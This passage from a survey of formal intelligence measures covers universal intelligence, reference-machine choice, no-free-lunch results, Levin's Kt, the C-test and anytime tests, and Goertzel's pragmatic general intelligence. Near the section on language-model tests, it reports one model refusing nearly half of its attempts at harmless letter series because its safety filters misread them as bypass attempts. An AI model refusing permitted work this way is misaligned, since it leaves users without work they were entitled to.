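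If two agents behave differently in a situation both can reach, such an environment exists for each of them. Hibbard's construction can give either environment half the weight, so one reference machine ranks the first agent higher and another ranks the second higher. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. By that standard, universal intelligence would not rank either agent in such a pair above the other.

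### No free lunch

Critics had earlier raised a related objection based on the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all optimization algorithms perform equally well on average across all finite problems, and Bruce Edmonds argued that this makes universal intelligence impossible.

The theorem follows from counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses rules that assign one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs. Once the outputs for three inputs are known, 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) still fit. For any fourth input, exactly one nineteenth of these rules give each possible output. A learner that treats all rules alike therefore learns nothing about the fourth output from the first three.

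Experience with earlier problems does not help either, because the same counting applies to sequences of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with one of the rules, and each day an input arrives and kills every creature whose rule gives the wrong output. After three days, every survivor's rule has given the right output for three inputs. If the original population contained every rule equally often, only one in 19 of these survivors will survive the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

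Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem assumes equal weights and theirs are unequal, but they allowed that a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. Leike and Hutter later showed that a computable agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by using a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period. So no limit that applies to all computable agents can lie below AIXI's score. There could still be a lower limit for machines that people can build, because the table would be enormous.

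### A world in which nothing repeats

Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for agents that interact with an environment. He modeled each environment as a machine with a finite number of internal states. On each turn, the machine's state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. If all machines with the same number of states have the same weight, and no machine ever returns to a state it has left, then every agent gets the same score. That score is the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

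For any given state and action, the proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 1 when the agent chooses that action in that state with an otherwise identical machine that gives 0. The agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches the state, because it has seen the same things up to then. The state never recurs, so the agent cannot use what it learns there. The two machines have equal weight, so the reward at that point averages 0.5. This holds for every state and action, and therefore for every agent.

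Equal weights alone are not enough to make all agents tie. The states must also not repeat, as a small example shows. Suppose a machine has one state and two buttons, and each button always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0. There are four such machines, all with equal weight. An agent that always presses the left button averages 0.5 a turn. Another agent presses left first, then presses left again if it got 1 and right if it got 0. It also averages 0.5 on the first turn, but it averages 0.75 on the second, because it gets 1 in both machines where the left button gives 1 and in one of the two where the left button gives 0.

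Equal weights are still necessary for the proof. If most of the weight went to machines in which a button that has given a reward once usually keeps giving rewards in later states, the second agent would win again, even though no state ever repeated.

Hibbard defends the condition on states by arguing that the second law of thermodynamics keeps the universe from ever returning exactly to an earlier state. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones, so Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must give more weight to environments where the past helps predict the future. This supports Legg and Hutter's decision to weight environments unequally.

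But unequal weights do not guarantee that agents will differ. Hibbard wanted to build a reference machine on which all agents nearly tie, but Legg and Hutter count each environment once, however many programs produce it, which upsets the equal weighting. Leike and Hutter avoided this problem by using closely related weights that add up all the programs producing each environment.

The "indifference prior" works for agents with a fixed lifetime. Suppose the agent lives for 100 turns and chooses between two actions on each turn. Every program on the new machine begins with 100 extra bits, one per turn, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the two actions on that turn. All combinations of the 100 bits have equal weight, so each action is as likely to reach the environment swapped as unswapped. The agent's choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, and all agents get the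 same score.

The machine is peculiar, since none of its programs is shorter than 100 bits, and the result fails if the agent lives longer. The machine still satisfies the formal requirements for a universal machine. Legg and Hutter's reply to Edmonds is right about the original theorem, but anyone defending their measure also has to explain why its particular unequal weights are good.

### Where the weight lies

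On any ordinary reference machine, a single complex environment hardly affects an agent's score, because an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Hibbard noted that, because the weights have a finite sum, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of every score. A less intelligent agent that makes lucky early choices in a few simple environments can therefore outscore a more intelligent agent that does better in all the difficult ones.

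As a group, though, complex environments count for more than this suggests, because there are so many of them. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ environments in which the agent has to guess a hidden string of 1,000 bits, one bit at a time. Their programs have to be somewhat longer than 1,000 bits, because each must also indicate where it ends so that no program is the beginning of another.

A program can mark where its description of a string ends by stating the string's length first. According to *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), marking the end of any description takes at most about twice the logarithm of its length in extra bits, plus a constant. The number 1,000 takes ten bits to write, and marking the end of those ten takes about seven more. So a program of roughly 1,017 bits, plus a constant that depends on the machine, is enough for any 1,000-bit string. Most strings have no program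 that is much shorter, and *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* cites a proof that at least a fixed fraction of the strings of each length have the greatest complexity possible for that length.

Ignoring the constant, the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ environments have a combined weight of about 2⁻¹⁷, or roughly one part in 100,000. That is small, but the total also includes the weights for infinitely many longer lengths.

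| Strings longer than | Estimated total weight, before the machine's constant |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 7% |
| 1 million bits | 3.5% |
| 1 trillion bits | 1.7% |

Squaring the length only halves the share. The true decline is even slower, because some very large lengths, such as a trillion, can be described much more briefly than by writing out their digits. In the long run, the share shrinks more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. A finite number of environments determine 99% of the score, but by this estimate they include strings of up to nearly 10²¹ bits.

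These guessing games do little to separate agents. Most strings of the same length have roughly equal weight, so the no-free-lunch counting argument nearly applies and no agent can do much better than chance across them. But a long program can also combine a simple game with a thousand bits of irrelevant detail, and an agent that can find the game will do well in a huge number of such environments. Complex environments can therefore affect the ranking, mainly through the simple patterns they contain. The size of this effect also depends on the reference machine. On the machine that favours chess, everything except chess has a total weight below 0.0005.

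### Simple machines

Legg and Hutter suggest restricting the reference machine to one with few internal states and symbols. This would probably exclude the machine that favours chess, which has to contain the rules of chess, but not necessarily one that favours something simple, such as doing nothing.

Another proposal is to require short translation programs in both directions between the new machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter calculated how long these programs are for their bad machines. With the indifference prior, the bad machine needs one extra bit per turn of the agent's life to run the standard machine's programs, so a limit of 100 bits would exclude it for a lifetime of 1,000 turns. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. If AIXI is to stick to its strategy whenever it expects more than 0.001, the bad machine needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.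 The length of the translation program in the other direction is a constant plus the lengths of the descriptions of the standard machine, the strategy and the number 0.001. "Do nothing" and 0.001 both have short descriptions, so a limit high enough to admit reasonable machines might admit this one too. Leike and Hutter also note that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone has to choose the standard machine.

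Sensible reference machines can also produce different rankings. In the coin game, a difference of about three bits in program length was enough to decide which of two simple agents ranked higher, and two ordinary programming languages could easily differ by that much. Legg and Hutter say that the order of their simple agents is not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. That is plausible for agents whose abilities differ as much as those of a random agent and one that learns, but it gives less reason to trust the ranking of two agents with similar abilities.

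Another restriction is to treat rewards and punishments symmetrically. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) study measures that do this in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, where punishments are negative rewards. One way to get such a measure is to give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward becomes an equal punishment and each punishment an equal reward. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores zero, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the mirror image. This gives zero to the idle agent and also to Deep Blue, which would keep trying to win at chess even if winning were punished. But a chess program that checked whether winning or losing was rewarded could still rank first if chess and its mirror image had most of the weight.

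### Length limits and ordinary languages

Hibbard proposed limiting the length of the environments' programs. A minimum length keeps a few very short programs from dominating the score. A maximum length makes the number of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as complexity grows, and complex environments could count for more than simple ones.

If weights still fall with program length, these limits alone do not prevent rigging. A designer could give chess a program of the minimum length and make every other program at least eleven bits longer, and chess would dominate as before. One also has to specify the programming language. Hibbard suggests an ordinary one with numerical operations, partly because its short programs would resemble the physical world. Environments would have a fixed amount of memory, and so a finite number of states.

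Using an existing programming language as the reference machine seems the most practical of the repairs. Nobody designed Fortran to make a particular agent look intelligent, and anyone can check how long a program is. Researchers could also agree on the language before they see the agents. But the choice of language still matters, because some languages come with large libraries. In a language with a chess library, chess might take a single line.

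Ebtekar and colleagues use the text of *Hamlet* to make the same point, that how long a description has to be depends on what its reader already has. One can specify the text by writing out the whole play, by giving a compressed file to someone who can open it, by giving a short download command to someone with internet access, or by naming the play to someone who knows it by heart.

### Recent work on the choice of machine

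Several researchers have looked for a way to select a reference machine without making an arbitrary choice. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural universal machines using a process that jumps at random from one machine to another, with jumps more likely when the translation program is short. The natural machines would be those where the process spends most of its time. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the process has no stable long-run distribution.

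Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice either. Young (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that every predictor that does this is equivalent to one that uses a single universal machine. The average needs a weight for each machine, so whoever sets the weights has in effect chosen a machine. Alexander and colleagues show similarly that, under weak technical conditions, any intelligence measure that adds up weighted performance over environments gives the same ranking as performance in one particular environment, so choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a single test.

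Much current theory simply fixes a reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that universal machines are not unique and then assumes a standard one. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls the reference machine a fundamental choice and uses the same one for all comparisons. Fixing a machine does no harm when a theorem holds for every machine, though the theorem's constants may be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a guarantee for trained predictors keeps its form after a change of machine, but the constants grow exponentially with the length of the program that translates between the machines.

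Ebtekar and colleagues measure program length from an "information vantage point" and give up on an absolute notion of simplicity. The vantage point includes everything already available to whoever is making the prediction, such as stored files and network connections. They prove that another predictor can do better than the ideal one for that vantage point only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This gives a principled reason to prefer some machines to others, because nobody today has access to a machine with next year's sports results built in.

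Applying this idea to universal intelligence would make scores depend on who was measuring and when. Chess, for example, would have a shorter description for someone with a chess library than for someone who had never heard of the game. The theorem also covers only prediction, where the predictor's output does not affect the data. It does not rule out a dogmatic prior, under which an agent can correctly predict everything it sees and still never try the action that would have earned more reward.

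## Turning the definition into a test for people and programs

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could use Legg and Hutter's definition to test a real agent. The agent would have to play infinitely many environments for infinitely many turns, and the tester would need Kolmogorov complexities that no program can calculate. The obvious fix is to sample some environments and stop each one after a fixed number of turns. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) points out that even this test might never finish, because the definition doesn't limit how long an environment takes to respond.

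### Counting the environment's running time

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that takes slow programs into account. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of running time to program length:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

Here t(p) is the number of steps that the reference machine U takes to produce x from the program p. Doubling the running time adds 1 to the total, as does making the program one bit longer. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 30, so a 25-bit program that produces x in 8 steps has a lower total, 28.

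A computer can in principle calculate Kt, because the search is finite, though often enormous. With ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, there is generally no way to tell whether a short program that is still running will ever produce x. With Kt, a tester who already has a program that produces x with a total of 30 can ignore all programs of 30 bits or more and stop any shorter one after 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), because its total can no longer be lower than 30.

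Kt also measures how hard it is to find a pattern by searching. Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. It needs at most about 2ˡ × t steps to find a program of length l that runs for t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of 2ˡ × t is l + log₂ t.

Environments have no final step, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use the slowest response in the first n turns as the running time. Without the limit n, some harmless environments would have infinite complexity. For example, an environment that checks whether each turn's number is prime takes longer and longer to respond as the numbers grow.

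Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior applies a similar idea to probabilities. If two programs have the same length and one takes twice as long to run, the slower one gets about half the weight. The Speed Prior adds up the weights of all the programs that produce the same data, whereas Kt uses only the best program.

Both measures penalize computation time in the environment but not in the agent, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly.

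### Letter series of known difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built a test on Kt in 1998. Their C-test (C for comprehension) asks people to continue letter series, as many IQ tests do, but a computer generates the series and Kt measures their difficulty. Two of the items are:

| Series | Kt | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j, … | 9 | m |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | 12 | g |

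The easier series moves three letters forward each time. The harder one alternates between two series, one going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other skipping every second letter (a, c, e, g).

Many rules fit any short series, as they did with 2, 4, 6, 8. The C-test therefore leaves out a series if two rules of similar length predict different next letters. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times. It is d if the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice.

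People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on an IQ test. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could score reasonably well on some IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as evidence that the C-test had important limits too. The C-test also doesn't measure exploration, because the person taking it sees the same letters whatever they do.

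### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an interactive test for any agent, including people, animals and programs. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any time and still get an estimate of the agent's intelligence, though the estimate improves as the test runs longer.

They use only environments in which the agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of turns. The agent can still make mistakes that it cannot undo, but it can always do something that affects its rewards. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position in which every move loses. Giving more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25 would help to fix this.

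Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random play must average zero in the long run. In one example, a robot has three buttons, each next to a cell, and the cells hold a white ball, a black ball and nothing, in varying order. The robot gets 1 for pressing the button next to the white ball, −1 for the one next to the black ball, and 0 for the one next to the empty cell. The white ball is in the left cell half the time and the black ball is never there, so a robot that always presses the left button averages 0.5. One that always presses the middle or the right button averages −0.25, and random pressing averages zero. A robot that looks for the white ball and presses the button next to it gets 1 every turn.

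The score is the average reward per turn, not the total. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drop Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward because it would make the average shrink towards zero as the test went on.

The test adapts its difficulty to the agent. It starts with the simplest environments and never repeats one. After each environment, the complexity level rises or falls in proportion to the agent's average reward, so a perfect result raises it by half and the worst possible result halves it. Because a slight failure lowers the level only slightly, an agent that does well in easy environments can't cheat by failing slightly to get back to them and do well again.

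Real time also affects the score. The first environment lasts one microsecond, and each one lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before. A fast program can start scoring almost at once, while a person gets zeros until the limit reaches a few seconds. Someone who needs four seconds per action would score nothing in the first 38 environments. A 20-minute test fits only about 50 environments, so even with perfect play in the rest, that person would average at most about 0.24. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that testers can choose a longer starting time if they know something about the agent, but then the score depends on that choice.

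A quick agent might also act at random until it got lucky and then stop. To prevent this, the test ignores some of the most recent rewards of an agent that stops early. If an agent takes ten actions in the first half of the time and then does nothing, only the rewards from the first five count.

Another version of the test limits the number of turns instead of the time. An agent that does badly under the time limit but well under the turn limit is probably slow but intelligent.

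### Sampling random programs

Shane Legg and Joel Veness tried a more direct method in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated programs at random, bit by bit, and used each program as an environment. A given program of length l comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ, so shorter programs automatically get more weight and nobody has to calculate a complexity. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample. (Like Leike and Hutter's weights, this counts every program that produces an environment, not just the shortest.)

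This avoids a huge search. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test required running more than 2 trillion programs.

Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine. BF is a minimal programming language with eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, change the number in a cell, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness added a command for random numbers. On each turn, the program can read the agent's past actions, and it writes an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The first bit of each program determines whether the signs of all its rewards are reversed, so random play averages zero.

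Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn, a cruder way of handling slow environments than Kt. They also replaced the cap on total reward with a fixed number of turns, so late rewards count as much as early ones. This gives slow learners a better chance than shrinking rewards would.

They tested six kinds of agent. With 100,000 turns per environment, the order from lowest to highest was:

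1. An agent that acts at random, which scored zero.
2. Freq, which records the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning. It keeps a table of how much reward to expect, now and later, from each action after each observation.
4. Q(λ), which also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
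6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per turn also raised its score consistently, but letting it consider more of the past seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

With fewer turns, all the agents that learn scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest because it learns slowly. The other agents stayed in the same order. It is therefore unclear whether MC-AIXI is more intelligent than Q-learning on this measure, because the answer depends on a test length that Legg and Veness chose.

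The pattern of results was otherwise much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of different symbols a memory cell can hold from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, or allowed more computation per turn. But these are small changes to one machine. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have only one data point on whether natural reference machines give sensible results, though they find it encouraging that BF was the first they tried.

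### People against Q-learning

These agents were all programs, but *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) gave people and a Q-learning program the same test. It was a simplified version of the anytime test, without the clock or the adaptive difficulty.

Each environment was a small board of connected cells. Two symbols, which the researchers called Good and Evil, moved around it in repeating patterns. A player received a positive reward for landing on the same cell as Good and a negative one for landing on the same cell as Evil. Players could see the whole board but had to work out which symbol was which. Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells each. The smallest environment lasted 20 turns and the largest 80, and the whole test took 350.

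The 20 participants were PhD students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that nothing would hint at which symbol was Evil. The researchers generated 20 tests and gave each test to one person and to Q-learning.

After each turn, Q-learning updates one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

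Here *s* is the arrangement of the board, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *s′* the new arrangement. The term with "max" is the table's current estimate for the best action from *s′*. The learning rate α was 0.05, so each result changed the estimate only slightly. The discount γ was 0.35, so rewards more than two or three turns away hardly counted. The program does not represent moving symbols or repeating patterns.

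Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, where random play would average zero. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.51), but with only 20 pairs, this does not prove that the two were equal. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. On this test, then, a simple learner did about as well as people, and a large human advantage is very unlikely.

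The number of cells made no significant difference either. The researchers also estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the movement pattern of Good and Evil. Both people and Q-learning earned less when the pattern was more complex, but the correlation was weaker for people (−0.26, against −0.44 for Q-learning).

### Why people did no better

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say that they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that the test was not general enough to show the real difference between it and people. A test may work for people and for machines separately but still fail to place them on the same scale. The same team had reported sensible results for machines alone in Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*. In that study, Q-learning did worse in harder environments, and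 its results differed from those of a random agent as expected.

One explanation is that the test used a poor sample of environments. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, note that Good and Evil never reacted to the player, that there was no noise, and that people could not use what they learned in one environment in the next. They add that the environments were simple enough for Q-learning's table to cover. That last claim fits the small boards better than the large ones. On nine cells, Good, Evil and the player can be arranged in 648 ways, and the player had only 80 turns, although a repeating pattern would produce only some of these arrangements. Legg and Veness suspect that random repeating patterns suit algorithms better than people.

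The comparison may also have been unfair. People had to interpret a screen, while Q-learning received the state of the board directly. The researchers had also tuned Q-learning for this kind of environment by trying 400 combinations of α and γ, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 turns. That comes to about 4 billion turns, compared with 350 for each person. However, people could remember earlier environments, while Q-learning started afresh each time. Testing Q-learning with settings chosen for some other task, or giving people hours of practice, would show how much the difference in preparation mattered.

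The problem may also lie in the definition. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the universal distribution, which gives more weight to environments with short programs. They argue that it makes rich interaction practically impossible, and that a better distribution would favour environments that reward accumulated knowledge and social skills. But they used simple random rules to draw their test's boards and movement patterns from a much narrower family, rather than sampling from the universal distribution, so the result is not direct evidence against Legg and Hutter's definition.

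A more faithful sample might not have helped people outscore Q-learning, though. Legg and Veness looked through their random BF programs and found that the shortest were not very interesting, while many of those with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. People might do no better than Q-learning on either kind. If so, the definition itself would measure little of what people are good at.

In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) put several learning algorithms together in social environments where they had to cooperate or compete. This makes the environments more reactive, but an agent's score then also depends on the other agents.

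### Tests of language models

Recent tests of this kind for language models use sequences again. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tests how well models compress and predict them, on the view that intelligence consists of finding short descriptions. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, leading models such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen were still far from general intelligence and often scored similarly.

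Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences, does not exclude those with more than one plausible continuation, and treats cultural knowledge as contamination. By his account, SuperARC's main finding is that models asked for the rule behind a sequence mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence". That is close to the shortest program for most binary strings, so the answer is a failure only when a shorter rule exists.

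Hernández-Orallo's new version of the C-test, published in October 2026, uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is a phrase in plain English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which continues the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The phrase's length in bits depends on how improbable its words are under the model, given the series, so predictable words add few bits. Kt is this length plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produces in working out the answer. If the model can continue a series such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without a hint, the program is empty and only the running time counts.

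The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a small model. Another model generated 151 series, and 71 of them had a consistent answer and no rival rule of similar length. For 51 of these, Qwen3-14B could produce the right continuation when given a suitable hint, which let Hernández-Orallo calculate Kt. Twelve models then had to give the next five terms of each series, without hints and with no mistakes. The table shows results for six of the models.

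| Model | Correct, out of 71 series | Kt above which estimated success is below one third |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 190 bits |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 182 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 171 bits |
| GPT-5 nano | 38% | 131 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 105 bits |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9% | 10 bits |

The hardest series had a Kt of 380 bits, so a small model can certify problems that much stronger models usually fail to solve. But only ten of the series were above 190 bits, so there is little data for the top of the scale.

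Refusals also affected the scores. Claude Fable 5.1 refused on nearly half of its attempts, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified strange series as efforts to bypass the filters. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version in which another model answers refused requests. That model supplied about two fifths of the replies, so the combined score of 52% is weak evidence of Fable's own ability.

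Kt predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.79 across all the models. Running time added almost nothing, since program length alone gave −0.78. Even counting the letters in the lowest-Kt phrase that produced the whole series gave −0.70. The choice of reference machine mattered more. The correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol was −0.65 with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, but −0.27 with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that could certify only 32 series.

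Using a language model this way makes the scale easier to interpret, because a rule counts as simple if people often talk about it. But it also makes the measure depend on human culture, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. The models only predict sequences, so the test, like the original C-test, leaves out exploration and planning. Hernández-Orallo did not give the test to people, so the scores do not show where a person would rank among the twelve models.

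## Weighting the environments that agents actually meet

When Hernández-Orallo uses a language model as the reference machine, rules that people often talk about count as simple. A more direct way to bring the real world into the formula is to weight each environment by how likely an agent is to meet it, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He wanted a measure that suited people and practical AI systems, which combine some general ability with specialisation in particular environments and goals.

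### Pragmatic general intelligence

Goertzel keeps Legg and Hutter's loop of actions, observations and rewards but separates the goal from the environment. A goal is a function that turns the history so far into rewards between 0 and 1. The agent receives the goal as an input. A kitchen is then a single environment in which an agent may be given the goal of making soup, finding the salt or washing up. Legg and Hutter's set-up would treat these as three environments, each with its own program.

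Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, defines the pragmatic general intelligence of an agent π as

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, |T|) · V(π, μ, g, T)

where the sum runs over environments μ, goals g and time windows T, and

- ν(μ) is the probability of the environment;
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment, so that making soup can count for a lot in a kitchen and for nothing at a chessboard;
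- τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a window of that length and 0 if it doesn't (an hour is reasonable for soup, a second is not);
- V is the total reward the agent can expect during the window.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the single weight 2^(−K(μ)) serves as both ν and γ, because the reward is part of the environment. Goertzel's formula uses the windows instead of Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward. That cap excluded the goal of keeping a patient alive for as long as possible, with every day counting equally. Goertzel's formula allows a close substitute, such as keeping the patient alive through the coming year.

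Universal intelligence is a special case of this formula. In this case, ν(μ) is proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), the environment displays Legg and Hutter's reward as part of each observation, and all the weight goes to one goal, collecting that reward. If the window starts on the first turn and grows without limit, the result approaches Legg and Hutter's score multiplied by a constant, which leaves the ranking of agents unchanged. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) also finds that the two approaches agree at the foundations, although Goertzel's puts more emphasis on the real world.

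The sum includes every window of a suitable length, whenever it starts, so a goal that an agent could pursue on any day of an endless life would count infinitely many times. Goertzel therefore restricts the definition to cases where the sum is finite. Because V is a total, not an average, a goal judged over 1,000 turns can also add a hundred times as much as one judged over ten, unless whoever sets the weights corrects for this.

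Real frequencies can also favour agents that don't learn. If only one coin game in 10,000 uses two-headed coins, the agent that always guesses one head beats the agent that repeats the last result, because trick coins are too rare to make responding to them worthwhile.

### Breadth

An agent could get a high score from a single common context, meaning one combination of environment, goal and window. Goertzel therefore measures breadth separately. Multiply the agent's competence in each context by the context's weight, then divide by the total, so that the contexts have shares p that add up to 1. Breadth is the entropy of these shares:

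H = − Σ p · log₂ p

It is zero if one context supplies everything, and two bits if four contexts supply equal shares. (Goertzel's figure for competence also divides achievement by the computation used. The examples here assume that every agent uses the same amount in every context.)

Take four equally weighted contexts: chess, cooking, finding the way around a building, and conversation.

| Agent | Competence in chess | Competence in each of the others | Pragmatic general intelligence | Breadth |
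|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 bits |
| Chess specialist | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.79 bits |
| Beginner | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.00 bits |

The generalist scores higher than the specialist, but the order reverses if chess has more than half the weight. The beginner is as broad as the generalist because breadth depends only on how competence is spread, so high breadth alone doesn't show that an agent is highly competent.

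Breadth can also fall when an agent improves. If the generalist's chess score rises from 0.50 to 1.00, its breadth drops from 2.00 to 1.92 bits, although it has lost no ability.

A worse problem is that the result depends on how one divides the contexts. Suppose someone splits chess into 16 contexts, each starting from a different opening and each with a sixteenth of the old weight. Neither agent's pragmatic general intelligence changes, provided each agent plays all the openings equally well. But the specialist's breadth rises to 4.25 bits and the generalist's only to 3.00, so the chess program now counts as broader. Goertzel hoped the measure would rigorously distinguish general from narrow AI. To do that, it would also have to account for how similar the contexts are, so that 16 kinds of chess did not count as 16 different abilities.

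### Ease of communication

Nobody can list every environment and goal with its probability, so a practical version needs a rule that generates the weights. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) suggested the embodied communication prior. A prior is a set of starting weights, and this one treats a thing as simple if agents with bodies can easily communicate it to others in their community.

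This differs a good deal from program length. Two people in the same room can agree on where to put a cup with a few words and a gesture, while a program written from scratch would have to describe the cup, the room and the gesture. A person can show someone how to tie a knot in seconds but may struggle to write the instructions down. Conversely, a short program can generate the digits of π, but pointing could not convey it.

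Goertzel chose communication for an evolutionary reason. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe say that human intelligence evolved largely because people with similar senses and ways of moving had to deal with one another in shared surroundings. They argue that programs are simple under the prior if they handle events, facts, skills and perceptions in a roughly human way.

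Goertzel meant the prior to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive focus on humans. Whether it does depends on the community whose communication it is based on. Dolphins would find different things easy to convey than humans do. For software agents that communicate by sending each other programs, ease of communication would roughly correspond to program length, so the weights would resemble Legg and Hutter's.

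### Numbers instead of symbols

Hibbard proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which needs no community. Actions and observations are then numbers, so agents can learn from similar cases. Suppose a heater warms a room to 18 degrees when set to 3 and to 20 degrees when set to 4. An agent that has never tried 3.5 can still guess 19. If the settings were arbitrary symbols with no order, the agent could not use the first two results to predict a third. Short programs that mix arithmetic with "if" statements mostly produce smooth responses with occasional jumps, such as when the heater's fuse blows.

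This captures one very general feature of the physical world, and anyone can check the programs. But it doesn't make environments such as kitchens or conversations likely, because a short numerical program is much more likely to resemble a heater than a person asking for directions.

### Games

Games include more of what people do. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed testing agents on a random sample of games. Games come with a score, people can learn them gradually, and there are games for almost every mental skill.

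Each game in the sample is specified by a string of text in a game description language. Schaul and colleagues measure a game's complexity as the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time, as in Levin's Kt, except that the description need not be the shortest. Each extra bit of complexity halves the chance of drawing the game. If the game has a fixed opponent, such as Deep Blue, the opponent's program and running time count too, so games against elaborate opponents are rare.

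Each agent gets a fixed amount of time per game and divides it between practice and assessment. Rewards during practice don't count. The agent decides when to switch to assessment and cannot switch back. Its score is the average over the games it completes after switching. A slow learner can therefore spend most of its time practicing, while an agent that reasons from the start can skip practice. Schaul and colleagues considered scoring improvement instead, but an agent could then do well by deliberately playing badly in early games.

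They also answer the objection that most random games would be meaningless. Every agent fails the impossible games and every reasonably capable agent wins the trivial ones, so the ranking depends on the interesting games. This is a good answer for the ranking, but a test might have to run for a long time to draw enough interesting games.

Whether the interesting games resemble anything people do depends on the language used to describe them. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of the Stanford General Game Playing Competition but six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. Another language describes only games like Pac-Man. The most promising suggestion is to take a game people already play, such as *Super Mario Bros*, and break it into parts (how enemies behave, how far Mario jumps, how points are scored). Random recombinations of these parts would be unfamiliar to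 the agent but still close to a game that people chose to play.

### Why only real environments might count

The general argument for these proposals has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents live in one world.
2. Skill in worlds that cannot occur is worthless.
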